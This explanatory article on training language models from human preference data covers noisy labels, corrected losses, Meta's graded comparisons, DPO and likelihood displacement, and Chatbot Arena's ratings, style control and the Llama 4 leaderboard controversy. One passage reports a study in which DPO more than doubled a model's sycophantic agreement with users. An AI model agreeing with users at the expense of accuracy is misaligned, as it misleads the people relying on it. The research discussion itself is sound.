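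The team then had GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs. Its labels matched the original ones on 96% of the 500 pairs with the largest gaps, 54% of those with gaps near zero, and 16% of those with the most negative gaps. If GPT-4 labels accurately, the average gap separates doubtful labels from reliable ones.

The 25% includes every choice the reward model failed to predict, so it isn't a count of mistakes. People sometimes choose the less popular of two similar replies without making an error.

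Wang and colleagues did not simply discard the doubtful pairs. In one version they flipped the labels. In another they used soft labels, which replace the usual loss with

−(1 − α) × log p − α × log(1 − p)

where p is the predicted chance of the recorded choice and α is a small number. With α = 0.1, the loss is lowest at p = 90%, so training stops widening the gap at 2.2. Soft labels also helped on the pairs with the largest gaps, where an ordinary reward model quickly reached almost zero loss by learning superficial patterns.

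The results depend on whose labels are used to test the reward models. On the original human labels, ordinary reward models were more accurate than the denoised ones, which the team attributes to overfitting the noise. On GPT-4's labels, the denoised models did better overall and were more stable. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty was also steadier with the denoised models. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies clearly better on harmful prompts, but the improvement on 100 helpfulness prompts was smaller. No people judged this comparison, and GPT-4 may favor the same kinds of responses as the reward models.

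Flipping labels has a worse problem when errors depend on content. In the confident-falsehood example, the reward model ranks the false reply first. A filter would therefore flag the labels from the 40% of raters who spotted the falsehood, and flipping them would make correct labels wrong.

### A loss corrected for the flip rate

Chowdhury and colleagues assume that all labels flip at one known rate and change the loss to undo the effect on average. Write L(recorded) for the usual loss on the recorded choice, and L(reversed) for the loss if the other reply had won. The corrected loss is

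[(1 − ε) × L(recorded) − ε × L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 20%, this is 1.33 × L(recorded) − 0.33 × L(reversed). To see why it works, suppose A is the real winner of a pair. The record is right with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it is wrong and the two losses trade places. On average, the terms for B winning cancel and the terms for A winning add up to (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε. Dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves exactly the loss that a correct label would have given.

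In the earlier example, where 90% of raters prefer A and 20% of labels flip, the methods settle at different gaps with plenty of data.

| Loss | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.05 |
| Soft labels, α = 0.2 | 0.59 |
| Corrected, ε = 0.2 | 2.20 |

Flipped labels shrink the gap in scores between two responses. Soft labels shrink it further, while the correction restores it. But the correction rewards a wider gap on every recorded choice, however wide the gap already is. A network flexible enough to fit each pair separately could therefore keep lowering the loss forever, including on flipped labels. The guarantee assumes that the scores stay within fixed limits.

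Chowdhury and colleagues tested the loss on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to provide the true preferences. They removed near-ties and flipped 40% of the labels at random. The table shows the policies' average sentiment scores, first for direct preference optimisation and then for the usual two-stage method.

| Training method | Clean labels | Ordinary loss | Soft labels | Corrected loss |
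|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The correction worked best both times, but the experimenters had added exactly the kind of noise it assumes, and they knew the rate. Anthropic's dialogues were a more realistic test. With the flip rate set to 10%, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the correction improved its win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for the ordinary loss and 39% for soft labels.

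A developer with real data has to guess the flip rate or tune it by trial and error, and no single rate describes raters whose reliability varies by topic, such as those who judge answers about recipes more reliably than answers about constitutional law. Wang and colleagues tried traditional methods for noisy labels and found them poorly suited to preferences, because these methods usually ignore the content of the example.

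### Why a flagged label need not be an error

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (May 2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues give a much higher estimate of the noise. They report that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are potentially noisy, compared with 3.6% in Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset.

The flags come from Cleanlab, an open-source library, not from the paper's own method. Cleanlab compares each label with the prediction of a classifier that was not trained on that example. For each label, it averages the classifier's confidence in that label over the examples that carry it. In its basic form, it flags an example if the classifier's confidence in a different label is at least the average for that different label.

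Pan and colleagues also score responses one at a time. They count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, about twice the number of comparisons, so presumably the winner of each comparison was labelled good and the loser bad. A good response that lost to a better one is then labelled bad, even though the rater chose correctly.

We can calculate how often this would happen with perfect raters. Suppose they always pick the better of two randomly drawn replies, and a classifier scores the quality of each reply exactly. It predicts that replies in the better half win and the rest lose. But in a quarter of comparisons both replies come from the better half, and one of them must lose. In another quarter both come from the worse half, and one must win. Half of all comparisons therefore contain one label that contradicts the classifier, so a quarter of all labels do, even though the raters made no mistakes.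 Cleanlab requires more than a contradiction to flag a label, so this isn't a forecast of how many it would flag. But if the classifier can hardly tell winners from losers, its average confidence is near 50% for both labels. A slight lean toward the opposite label is then enough for a flag, and the share of labels flagged can approach half.

HelpSteer doesn't have this problem, because its raters scored each response for helpfulness, and the researchers then divided the scores into high and low. The highest figure in the study, 48%, is for SHP, which compares Reddit comments. The gap between 39% and 3.6% may therefore reflect the form of the question as much as the care of the raters.

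The reward model's accuracy is also evidence that the 39% is not an error rate. If 39% of the workers' choices were random flips, no model could predict more than 61% of them, but Anthropic's predicted between 67% and 74%. This limit doesn't apply to errors that workers share, because those are predictable, but a classifier trained on the same labels would learn them too and rarely flag them.

Some of the apparent noise may come from weak models. Oprea and Bâra trained ten language models on HH-RLHF and measured how well their scores separated chosen from rejected replies, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All ten stayed below 0.74. Adding the reply's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal raised the best result to 0.84. All four can be computed from the text, so the original models had missed patterns in the choices.

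Pan and colleagues propose a method that drops the labels that fit worst. It matches labelled responses to the reward model's predictions, and the penalty for a match is higher if the texts differ in meaning or the label and the prediction disagree. Finding the matching with the lowest total penalty is called an optimal transport problem. The method matches only a fixed share of the data, set by Cleanlab's estimate of the noise, and ignores the rest. For HH-RLHF, it would ignore 39% of the labels.

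The researchers tested the method on HelpSteer and two other datasets with few flags, but not on HH-RLHF, and flipped 20% of the training labels themselves. On HelpSteer, the method reduced the average squared error on clean test labels from 0.083 to 0.063, while the best rival method reached 0.066. The method assumes that correct labels agree with the labels of similar responses more than wrong labels do. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold when the errors follow a pattern.

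## Graded choices at Meta, and training without a separate reward model

Anthropic dropped its workers' weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. Meta asked raters to grade how strongly they preferred the response they chose, then used the grades in training. *Llama 2* (2023) describes the resulting chat model and the 1,418,091 comparisons collected for it, more than eight times as many as in Anthropic's published dataset.

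A rater wrote a prompt, read two responses and picked one. The responses came from two variants of the model with different sampling settings, which made them less alike. The rater then graded the chosen response as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta used pairs rather than larger sets mainly to cover as many different prompts as possible.

The comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. Over time, near-ties became much more common and clear preferences rarer, because the model had improved and raters were often comparing two good responses.

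### One score for helpfulness, another for safety

Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately, with different instructions, and trained a reward model on each kind. As Anthropic had found, the two goals can conflict, and a single model would have to identify dangerous prompts as well as the better response. For example, a clear explanation of how a Ponzi scheme works scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to help someone sell cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

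The table shows how often each reward model predicted the rater's choice on new pairs of its own kind.

| Grade | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

On near-ties, the models did little better than guessing. Their overall accuracy was lower than InstructGPT's 72%, but it depends heavily on how many near-ties the test contains. Meta argues that accuracy on the clearer pairs matters most for improving the policy.

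The evidence for using separate models is mixed. The safety model predicted only 56.2% of choices on helpfulness pairs, but the helpfulness model, whose training data included some safety comparisons, predicted 62.8% on safety pairs, nearly as many as the safety model did. These figures don't show how well a single model would have done if Meta had trained it evenly on both kinds of comparison.

In the safety task, raters also recorded whether each response was safe, which a choice alone can't show. Both responses were unsafe in 35% of these comparisons. Meta added a term to the loss to train the safety model on these labels, and the share of unsafe responses that scored below a fixed cut-off rose from 73% to 90%. The model's accuracy in predicting choices rose by less than a percentage point. Meta also left out comparisons in which the rater had picked an unsafe response over a safe one,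 assuming that people prefer safer responses.

### How a margin uses the grade

Whatever the grade, the ordinary loss is −log σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen response's lead in score. Meta changed it to

−log σ(gap − m)

where the margin m depends on the grade. In the larger of the two versions that Meta tried, m is 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for a near-tie. The chosen response therefore needs a bigger lead before the loss becomes small. The table shows the loss and the push on the two scores, in the same units as in the egg example.

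| Grade | Margin | Loss at a gap of 1 | Push | Loss at a gap of 4 | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Better | 2 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 0 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

When the gap between the scores is 1, a clear preference pushes them apart more than three times as hard as it would without a margin. At a gap of 4, a slight preference has almost no effect, but a clear one still pushes as hard as an ungraded choice does at a gap of 1.

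The margin also changes what the scores mean. Suppose 90% of raters call A significantly better than B, and the other 10% call B significantly better than A. The ordinary loss is lowest when A scores 2.2 higher than B, which corresponds to a 90% preference for A under the Bradley–Terry formula. With the large margin, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 5.1, which would correspond to a 99.4% preference. Meta found that margins pushed scores towards two extremes, and warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes.

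### Whether margins help

Adding a margin improved accuracy on helpfulness pairs only slightly, from 62.5% to 63.0% with the small margin and 62.9% with the large one. The large margin raised accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, but slightly lowered it on near-ties. Even without a margin, accuracy fell from 79% on the clearest pairs to about 55% on near-ties, so the choices alone probably contained much of the information in the grades. Raters also agreed with each other more often on the clear pairs.

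Meta dropped the margin for its next model because it helped less as the data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It kept the four grades but used them as a filter, training both the reward model and the policy only on pairs graded "significantly better" or "better". OpenAI's 2020 summarization team had found that low-confidence answers were still worth keeping, but it had far fewer comparisons to work with.

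Llama 3's raters could also improve the response they picked, by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to change. The edited version ranked above the chosen one, so some prompts had three ranked responses instead of two. This helps when both original responses are poor, since the rater can add a better one.

### Grades as ordered categories

Margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 are guesses, and the Bradley–Terry model doesn't explain why a person would answer "slightly better". In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a standard statistical method for ordered answers, such as "mild", "moderate" and "severe". Their reward model learns thresholds along with the scores, and each grade covers the range of score gaps between two thresholds. Random variation in the rater's judgement can shift an answer to a neighbouring grade.

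Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching negative values for the other response, and A leads B by 2. The chance of a grade is the difference between two logistic functions. For "better", it is

σ(3 − 2) − σ(1.5 − 2) = 0.73 − 0.38 = 0.35

In the same way, the chance is 27% for "significantly better", 20% for "slightly better" and 11% for "about equal", which leaves about 8% for all the grades that favour B. If the rater answers "slightly better", training narrows the gap, because a gap of 2 is too wide for that answer. In contrast, the margin loss widens A's lead whenever the rater chooses A, even if the preference is slight.

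Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on each of two Nvidia datasets with seven grades, then tested them on two benchmarks. Their best version had the highest average score in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. It scored higher than Meta's margin in nine combinations, lower in two and the same in one, with an average advantage of about 2 points. Older methods that weight strong preferences more heavily or turn grades into soft labels sometimes had the highest score.

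These comparisons test ways of using grades, not whether grades are worth collecting. For one language model, Afsharrad and colleagues also compared their method with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model that ignored the grades. On one benchmark, the graded model made 282 errors and the ordinary one made 433. When the graded model was wrong, its average gap was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary one. The smaller gap is less impressive than it looks, because the method penalises large thresholds, and that penalty may shrink all the scores.

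They also shifted the training labels by one grade, and the benchmark results hardly changed even when every label was wrong. They attribute this to the thresholds adapting. Another possible explanation is that the benchmarks measure only which response scores higher, and that may not depend much on the exact grades.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tested margins in direct preference optimisation (DPO) on synthetic data. A fixed margin of 1 left accuracy on new pairs at 69%, while margins based on the true strength of each preference raised it to 70% or 71%. The grade therefore seems to matter slightly more than the margin itself.

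### From the best policy to a loss on pairs

Llama 2 learned through its reward models, by imitating the best of several responses and later by reinforcement learning as well. For the last stage of Llama 3's training, Meta used DPO, which trains the policy directly on pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty:

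new probability = original probability × exp(score / β) / Z

Nobody can calculate Z for a language model, so Rafailov and colleagues use the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

score = β × log(new probability / original probability) + β × log Z

The last term is still unknown, but it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and the unknown term cancels:

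P(A over B) = σ(β × log(new A / original A) − β × log(new B / original B))

"New A" is the new policy's probability of writing A. A developer can calculate everything on the right-hand side by running the two models on the two texts. DPO treats the policy in training as already the best one for some unknown score, and adjusts it until this formula predicts the raters' choices, whereas the usual method fits the scores first and then looks for the best policy. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the recorded choice.

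The egg example confirms the algebra. At β = 0.5, the best policy wrote A, B and C with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while the original model wrote each a third of the time. β × log(new/original) is then 0.35 for A, −0.15 for B and −0.65 for C. Each number is 0.65 lower than the original score (1.0, 0.5 and 0 respectively), so the gaps between them are the same. The 0.65 is β × log Z.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this loses nothing. For any set of scores, some policy gives the same predicted choices.

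### One update on the egg answers

Suppose the policy starts as a copy of the original model, and the user picks B over A. Both ratios are 1, so the formula gives B a 50% chance and the loss is 0.69. Training then pushes up the logarithm of B's probability relative to the rest and pushes A's down equally. The size of each push is β times the chance the formula gave A, or 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

If the policy could adjust the three responses freely, a step size of 1 would raise B's probability from 33% to 42%, lower A's from 33% to 25%, and lower C's to just under 33%. The formula would then give B a 56% chance of being preferred to A, the loss would be 0.58, and the next push on this pair would be 0.22.

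The push shrinks as the policy learns the pair. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, so that every push was equally hard, the model's text could degenerate. But the push never reaches zero, so repeated training on the same pair keeps lowering A's probability. A reward model can also widen the gap between two responses too far, but the KL penalty then limits how much this changes the policy, whereas DPO widens the gap in the policy itself.

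Llama 3 used β = 0.1. To express a 90% preference at that setting, the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one has to rise by a factor of about 3.5 billion. The change per token is much smaller. The average response in Llama 3's preference data had 284 tokens, and if all the change came from one response of that length, each token's probability would change by about 8%.

### What a separate reward model still does

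DPO needs no reward model and no new responses during training, so it is much simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less computing. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as the usual method. Meta found that DPO also took less computing than reinforcement learning at large scale and gave better results, especially at following instructions.

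The policy contains a score of sorts, since β × log(new/original) can be calculated for any text, but training uses it only on responses already in the dataset. If the policy starts writing a new kind of bad response, the dataset has no comparison to correct it, whereas a reward model would at least score it.

Meta therefore kept a separate reward model for Llama 3. For each prompt, the current model generated 10 to 30 responses, and Meta used the reward model to select the best one. It then trained the next model to imitate that response before starting DPO. Meta repeated the cycle six times. It trained the reward model on all the suitable comparisons collected so far, but for DPO it used mainly the most recent batches, whose responses were closer to what the current policy would generate.

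### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends on how much the chosen response's probability grows relative to the rejected one's, so it can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose A and B each start at 30%, and raters pick B. If training cuts B to 20% and A to 2%, then at β = 0.5 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.27. The other 78% of the probability now goes to responses that nobody compared.

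*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It isn't always harmful, since the probability may go to responses as good as the chosen one. But it can be severe, even when a model is trained on a single prompt with one-word responses. When the two responses were similar in meaning, the words that gained the most probability were often the opposite of the preferred one. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on test data as well as training data.

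Both papers link the problem to similarity between the chosen and rejected responses. The same network assigns probabilities to both, so a change that makes the rejected response less likely also affects a chosen response with similar features. Common datasets contain many such pairs because they consist of several language models' answers to the same prompt.

Llama 3's developers added a second term to the loss, with a weight of 0.2, that rewards a higher probability for the chosen response. They also excluded formatting markers, such as the one that ends a response, from the loss. Both responses contain these markers, so the loss would try to raise and lower the same marker's probability at once, which may explain why some models repeated themselves or stopped abruptly. Discarding the weakly graded pairs may have helped too, if the responses in those pairs were the most alike.

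### Human choices in recent training recipes

DPO doesn't require a person to make the choices. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes preference training on two main kinds of machine-made pairs. Half of the roughly 250,000 main pairs were made without a judge. The response from a language model with 32 billion parameters was always labeled as chosen, and the response from one with 0.6 billion as rejected. GPT judged the other half. Using better models to write the responses brought no improvement by itself, and the developers found that a strong contrast between the two responses was critical. After DPO, Olmo 3 goes through reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

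Machine-made pairs have their own biases. Olmo 3's unfiltered data favoured longer responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement, which means agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy, more than doubled after DPO and stayed high afterwards. The pairs judged by GPT led to less sycophancy than the pairs from a large and a small model. Human raters who enjoy agreement can't be the direct cause, but the language models involved may have become sycophantic through earlier human feedback.

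Nvidia still uses human choices, mainly to train models that judge responses. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) was trained on 82,000 pairs, about 50,000 of them from two datasets with human judgments. Nvidia also generated pairs in which the stronger language model wrote the bad response and the weaker one wrote the good response, for example by giving the stronger model a slightly different question. *Olmo 3* used the larger model's response as the better one, but Nvidia wanted pairs that were harder for its reward model to judge.

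*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it judges. It learned from graded human comparisons, synthetic safety data, and votes on Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. The report cites several recent studies to argue that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley–Terry reward models and are harder to exploit. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a generative reward model to compare every pair of responses to a prompt. For 16 responses, that would take 120 comparisons, far more than a person would be asked to make.

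In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses a program to supply the reward for tasks that are easy to check, such as code with tests. For other tasks, it dropped reward models that output a single number. Instead, the policy itself evaluates responses against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its evaluations and its responses. DeepSeek reports better results with a minimal set of human annotations. But the policy may overlook the same flaws when it evaluates responses as when it writes them, and the few human annotations would have to reveal those flaws.

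Less is known about how the most popular closed models are trained. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, although professional workforces still produce data for the most popular ones. As of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. New teams turn to AI judges partly because of cost. Lambert gives an example of a small contract for human comparisons that costs about $500,000, and he expects buyers to throw out more of the early batches because of poor quality.

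## Public votes between anonymous chatbots

Some of the human choices that Nvidia used to train Nemotron 3 Nano came from a public website for comparing chatbots. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began collecting votes there in April 2023 and called it Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any prompt and gets responses from two anonymous language models. The visitor can then vote for one, press "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting until one looks better. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

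In September 2024 the project moved from LMSYS, the research collective that had run it, to its own site (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The Next Web (2026) reports that the project became a company in April 2025, founded by Anastasios Angelopoulos, Wei-Lin Chiang and Ion Stoica, all from Berkeley. It has been called Arena since January 2026. Arena said it then had more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries and 60 million conversations a month.

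Investors now own part of Arena. The University of California's investment office co-led a funding round in January 2026. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), a report on HedgeCo, puts the company's value in October at $3.1 billion. Arena makes money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. LMArena (2026), as the company was then called, listed OpenAI, Google and xAI among those it works with, so it has a commercial interest in companies it also ranks.

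### From votes to ratings

A reward model scores individual responses, but Arena gives one score to each system. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the gap between two systems' scores into the chance that one beats the other. The operators fit the scores to all the votes at once, so two systems can be compared even if they have never been paired. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports win rates that allow a rough check of the formula. GPT-4 Turbo beat an older GPT-4 in 68% of their battles, which implies a score gap of 0.75, and the older GPT-4 beat Mistral 7B in 80%, which implies a gap of 1.39. Adding the gaps predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would beat Mistral 7B 89% of the time, and it won 90% of 144 battles. The same method predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would beat Llama 2 13B 85% of the time, but it won 79% of 157 battles.

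Arena converts the scores to a scale like the one used for chess ratings. In chess, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. If Arena's points work the same way, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and a 20-point lead about 53%.

By January 2024 the site had about 8,000 votes per system, so it didn't have the shortage of comparisons that affects reward models. But its scores can't be used to judge a new response, and they depend on what visitors ask. In a test judged by GPT-4 Turbo instead of people, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B 97% of the time on 30 prompts about programming games in Python, but only 53% of the time on 30 prompts about films. A site with more film fans would presumably have shown a smaller gap between the two systems.

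Chiang and colleagues mostly treat a vote as a win or a loss. Their formulas also allow outcomes between 0 and 1, so a tie could count as half a win for each side, but the paper doesn't give the exact weight for a tie. If "both are bad" counts as an ordinary tie, the fit doesn't record that both systems failed.

Pairs that the site shows often would dominate an unweighted fit, so the operators weight each vote to offset how often its pair appears. A system's rank is one plus the number of systems whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so several systems can share a rank.

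### Who votes, and how carefully

Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who like trying new models. About 77% of the conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese. The prompts fell into about 600 topics, and the largest, word play, made up only 1%. Other topics included poetry, cooking, databases and medical questions. None of this shows how users compare with the wider public in age, work or opinions.

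To test the votes, the team took 160 battles from each of two match-ups and had Berkeley graduate students judge the same responses without knowing which model had written which. The students checked facts with search engines and spent three to five minutes on each comparison.

The table shows how often the judges agreed. The "by chance" columns show how often they would have agreed if they had favoured GPT-4 Turbo just as often but ignored the particular responses.

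| Who judged | Against Llama 2 13B | By chance | Against GPT-3.5 Turbo | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors and first expert | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Visitors and second expert | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| Two experts | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. But GPT-4 Turbo won most of these comparisons, so judges would often agree by chance. In one case the visitors agreed with an expert slightly less often than chance would predict. The chance figures assume there were no ties, and would be lower if judges could also declare ties.

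The votes seem more reliable as evidence about whole systems. Visitors preferred GPT-4 Turbo 81% of the time in one match-up and 76% in the other, while the experts preferred it between 83% and 89% of the time. Both groups favored the same system, but its lead was smaller in the visitors' votes, which is the effect random mistakes would have.

The mistakes may not be random, though. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between visitors and experts to visitors' mistakes and overlooked factual errors. Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* tested crowd workers, experts and language models on deliberately flawed answers and reports a concerning bias in how they rated answers with factual errors. A system that is often convincingly wrong could therefore gain votes, and adding more voters would not remove that advantage.

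### Giving presentation its own score

In August 2024 the operators asked why GPT-4o mini, a small model, ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tests whether the reason was presentation. The method, called style control, adds four differences between the responses to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A wins) = σ(score A − score B + g₁ × length + g₂ × lists + g₃ × headers + g₄ × bold)

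For each feature, the difference is

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

which the team then normalised so that the features could be compared. Dividing by the total means that 520 tokens against 500 counts as a difference of 0.02, while 40 against 20 counts as 0.33. The fit finds the four weights, g₁ to g₄, along with the systems' scores. If longer responses tend to win whichever system wrote them, length gets the credit and the systems that write at length lose some of theirs.

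| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When two systems have equal scores, a weight of 0.249 on length gives a response that is one normalised unit longer a 56% chance of winning. A response with one more normalised unit of lists has only a 51% chance. Lists seem to matter more when the regression leaves out length, probably because long responses tend to contain more lists.

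A small advantage in each battle can still move a system several places, because many systems have similar scores. The next table shows overall ranks under each version.

| System | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

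On prompts that the site classed as hard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second to joint first, while GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh. ChatGPT-4o ranked first on both lists, so style did not fully explain the rankings.

The regression can't show whether length makes a response better. Suppose systems A and B each win half their battles when their responses are equally long, but A wins 73% when its response is one unit longer. The fit gives the systems equal scores and gives length a weight of 1. A's longer responses might include reasoning steps that readers needed, or they might contain padding that readers mistook for effort. The votes and lengths are the same in both cases, so the fit is too. Style control therefore removes the credit A got for length, whether or not A deserved it.

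LMSYS acknowledged this problem, giving step-by-step explanations as an example, and hoped to run randomised trials. Showing people the same content at different lengths would test the effect of padding directly. Adding more features to the regression doesn't solve the problem. Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and emotional tone as features in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, but a positive tone may also go with better answers.

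The right correction can also differ by task. In the August 2025 entry of the *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena's operators reported that style had different effects in new search results, so they returned the search ranking to the ordinary formula. In May 2026 they used the same technique to correct votes from some ordinary chats they had begun turning into battles, after finding that these votes favoured the response on the left and systems from the same company as the earlier replies. Correcting for position is less ambiguous than correcting for style, because being on the left doesn't make a response better and so the correction can't remove deserved credit.

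### The Llama 4 model that Meta tuned for votes

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, but the version that had done so well on the site was a different model, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said that this model was customised to optimise for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, added the released version to the site and promised to change their rules.

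The statement attributed the problem to Meta's interpretation of the policy, which leaves open whether Meta meant to mislead anyone. The model's name did contain "Experimental", and most chatbot developers tune their models on preferences. Readers would naturally have taken Arena's rating as a rating of the model they could download, though it may have been a fair measure of how much visitors liked the version they voted on.

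### Private tests and access to data

Later that month, a team from the AI developer Cohere and several universities published a broader criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). They examined 2 million battles and 243 models, and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the main site before releasing Llama 4, while Google had tested ten and Amazon seven. Developers could test several variants and publish only the best score.

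Part of the winner's advantage is luck, just as the top-scoring of many responses has usually been scored too high. To measure this luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so we would expect a 17-point gap from chance. If those are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

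They also submitted two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Luck alone would rarely produce a gap that large. In this case, the developer learns which variant visitors prefer, and the gain from choosing it doesn't fade as more people vote.

Arena disputed the size of the effect. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues had found a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, although the revised paper also gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. Arena pointed out that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. This answers the argument about luck, provided that enough new votes arrive. If the lucky 3,000 votes stay in the calculation, another 3,000 would remove only about half of the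 error.

Arena replied that when variants really differ, a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic laboratories, and objected that only some developers seemed to know they could test variants privately. Arena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024, that anyone could submit variants if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that Cohere competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product.

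The second complaint was that some developers received more data than others. Developers can see the prompts visitors send to their models, so they collect more prompts when their models appear more often. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. On its busiest day, a model from either company took part in about 34% of battles, compared with about 3% for the most exposed model from Reka, a small developer. Arena said it showed the best models more often to improve users' experience. The weights in the fit can correct the ratings for this uneven exposure, but other developers still receive fewer prompts.

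Arena also objected to a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and put the figure at 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as open. In the revised paper, fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data, and models with downloadable weights but less open licences received another 29.7%. The total is 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the data helps by training models on mixtures with different amounts of it. Increasing its share from zero to 70% raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't directly measure visitors' votes. The result is still evidence that a model can get much better at the kinds of prompts the site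 attracts without improving as much elsewhere.

### What has changed since

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those from private tests, and to limit how many variants each developer could test at once. Arena has done neither. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several private variants if there is capacity. Developers receive the results privately and can withdraw the variants.

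Other rules are stricter. Since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as preliminary if it includes votes cast before the model's release, and the label stays until enough new votes arrive. Arena originally planned to do this only when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel. A developer that wants a model listed before release must now confirm in writing that the released version will be identical. Arena removes the model if the two versions differ, a rule that would have covered the Llama 4 case. Once testing of a public model begins, nobody can stop it to hide a bad result.

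Arena has changed how often it shows each model too. Under the policy LMArena (2025) published in September, models with higher scores appeared more often. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated April, makes each model's chance of appearing "typically uniform", with exceptions such as new or leading models. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had quietly disappeared and only 47 on the official list. Since September 2025 it has removed votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns, but this filter targets arbitrary votes, not sincere ones from people who missed an error.

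### Votes as training data

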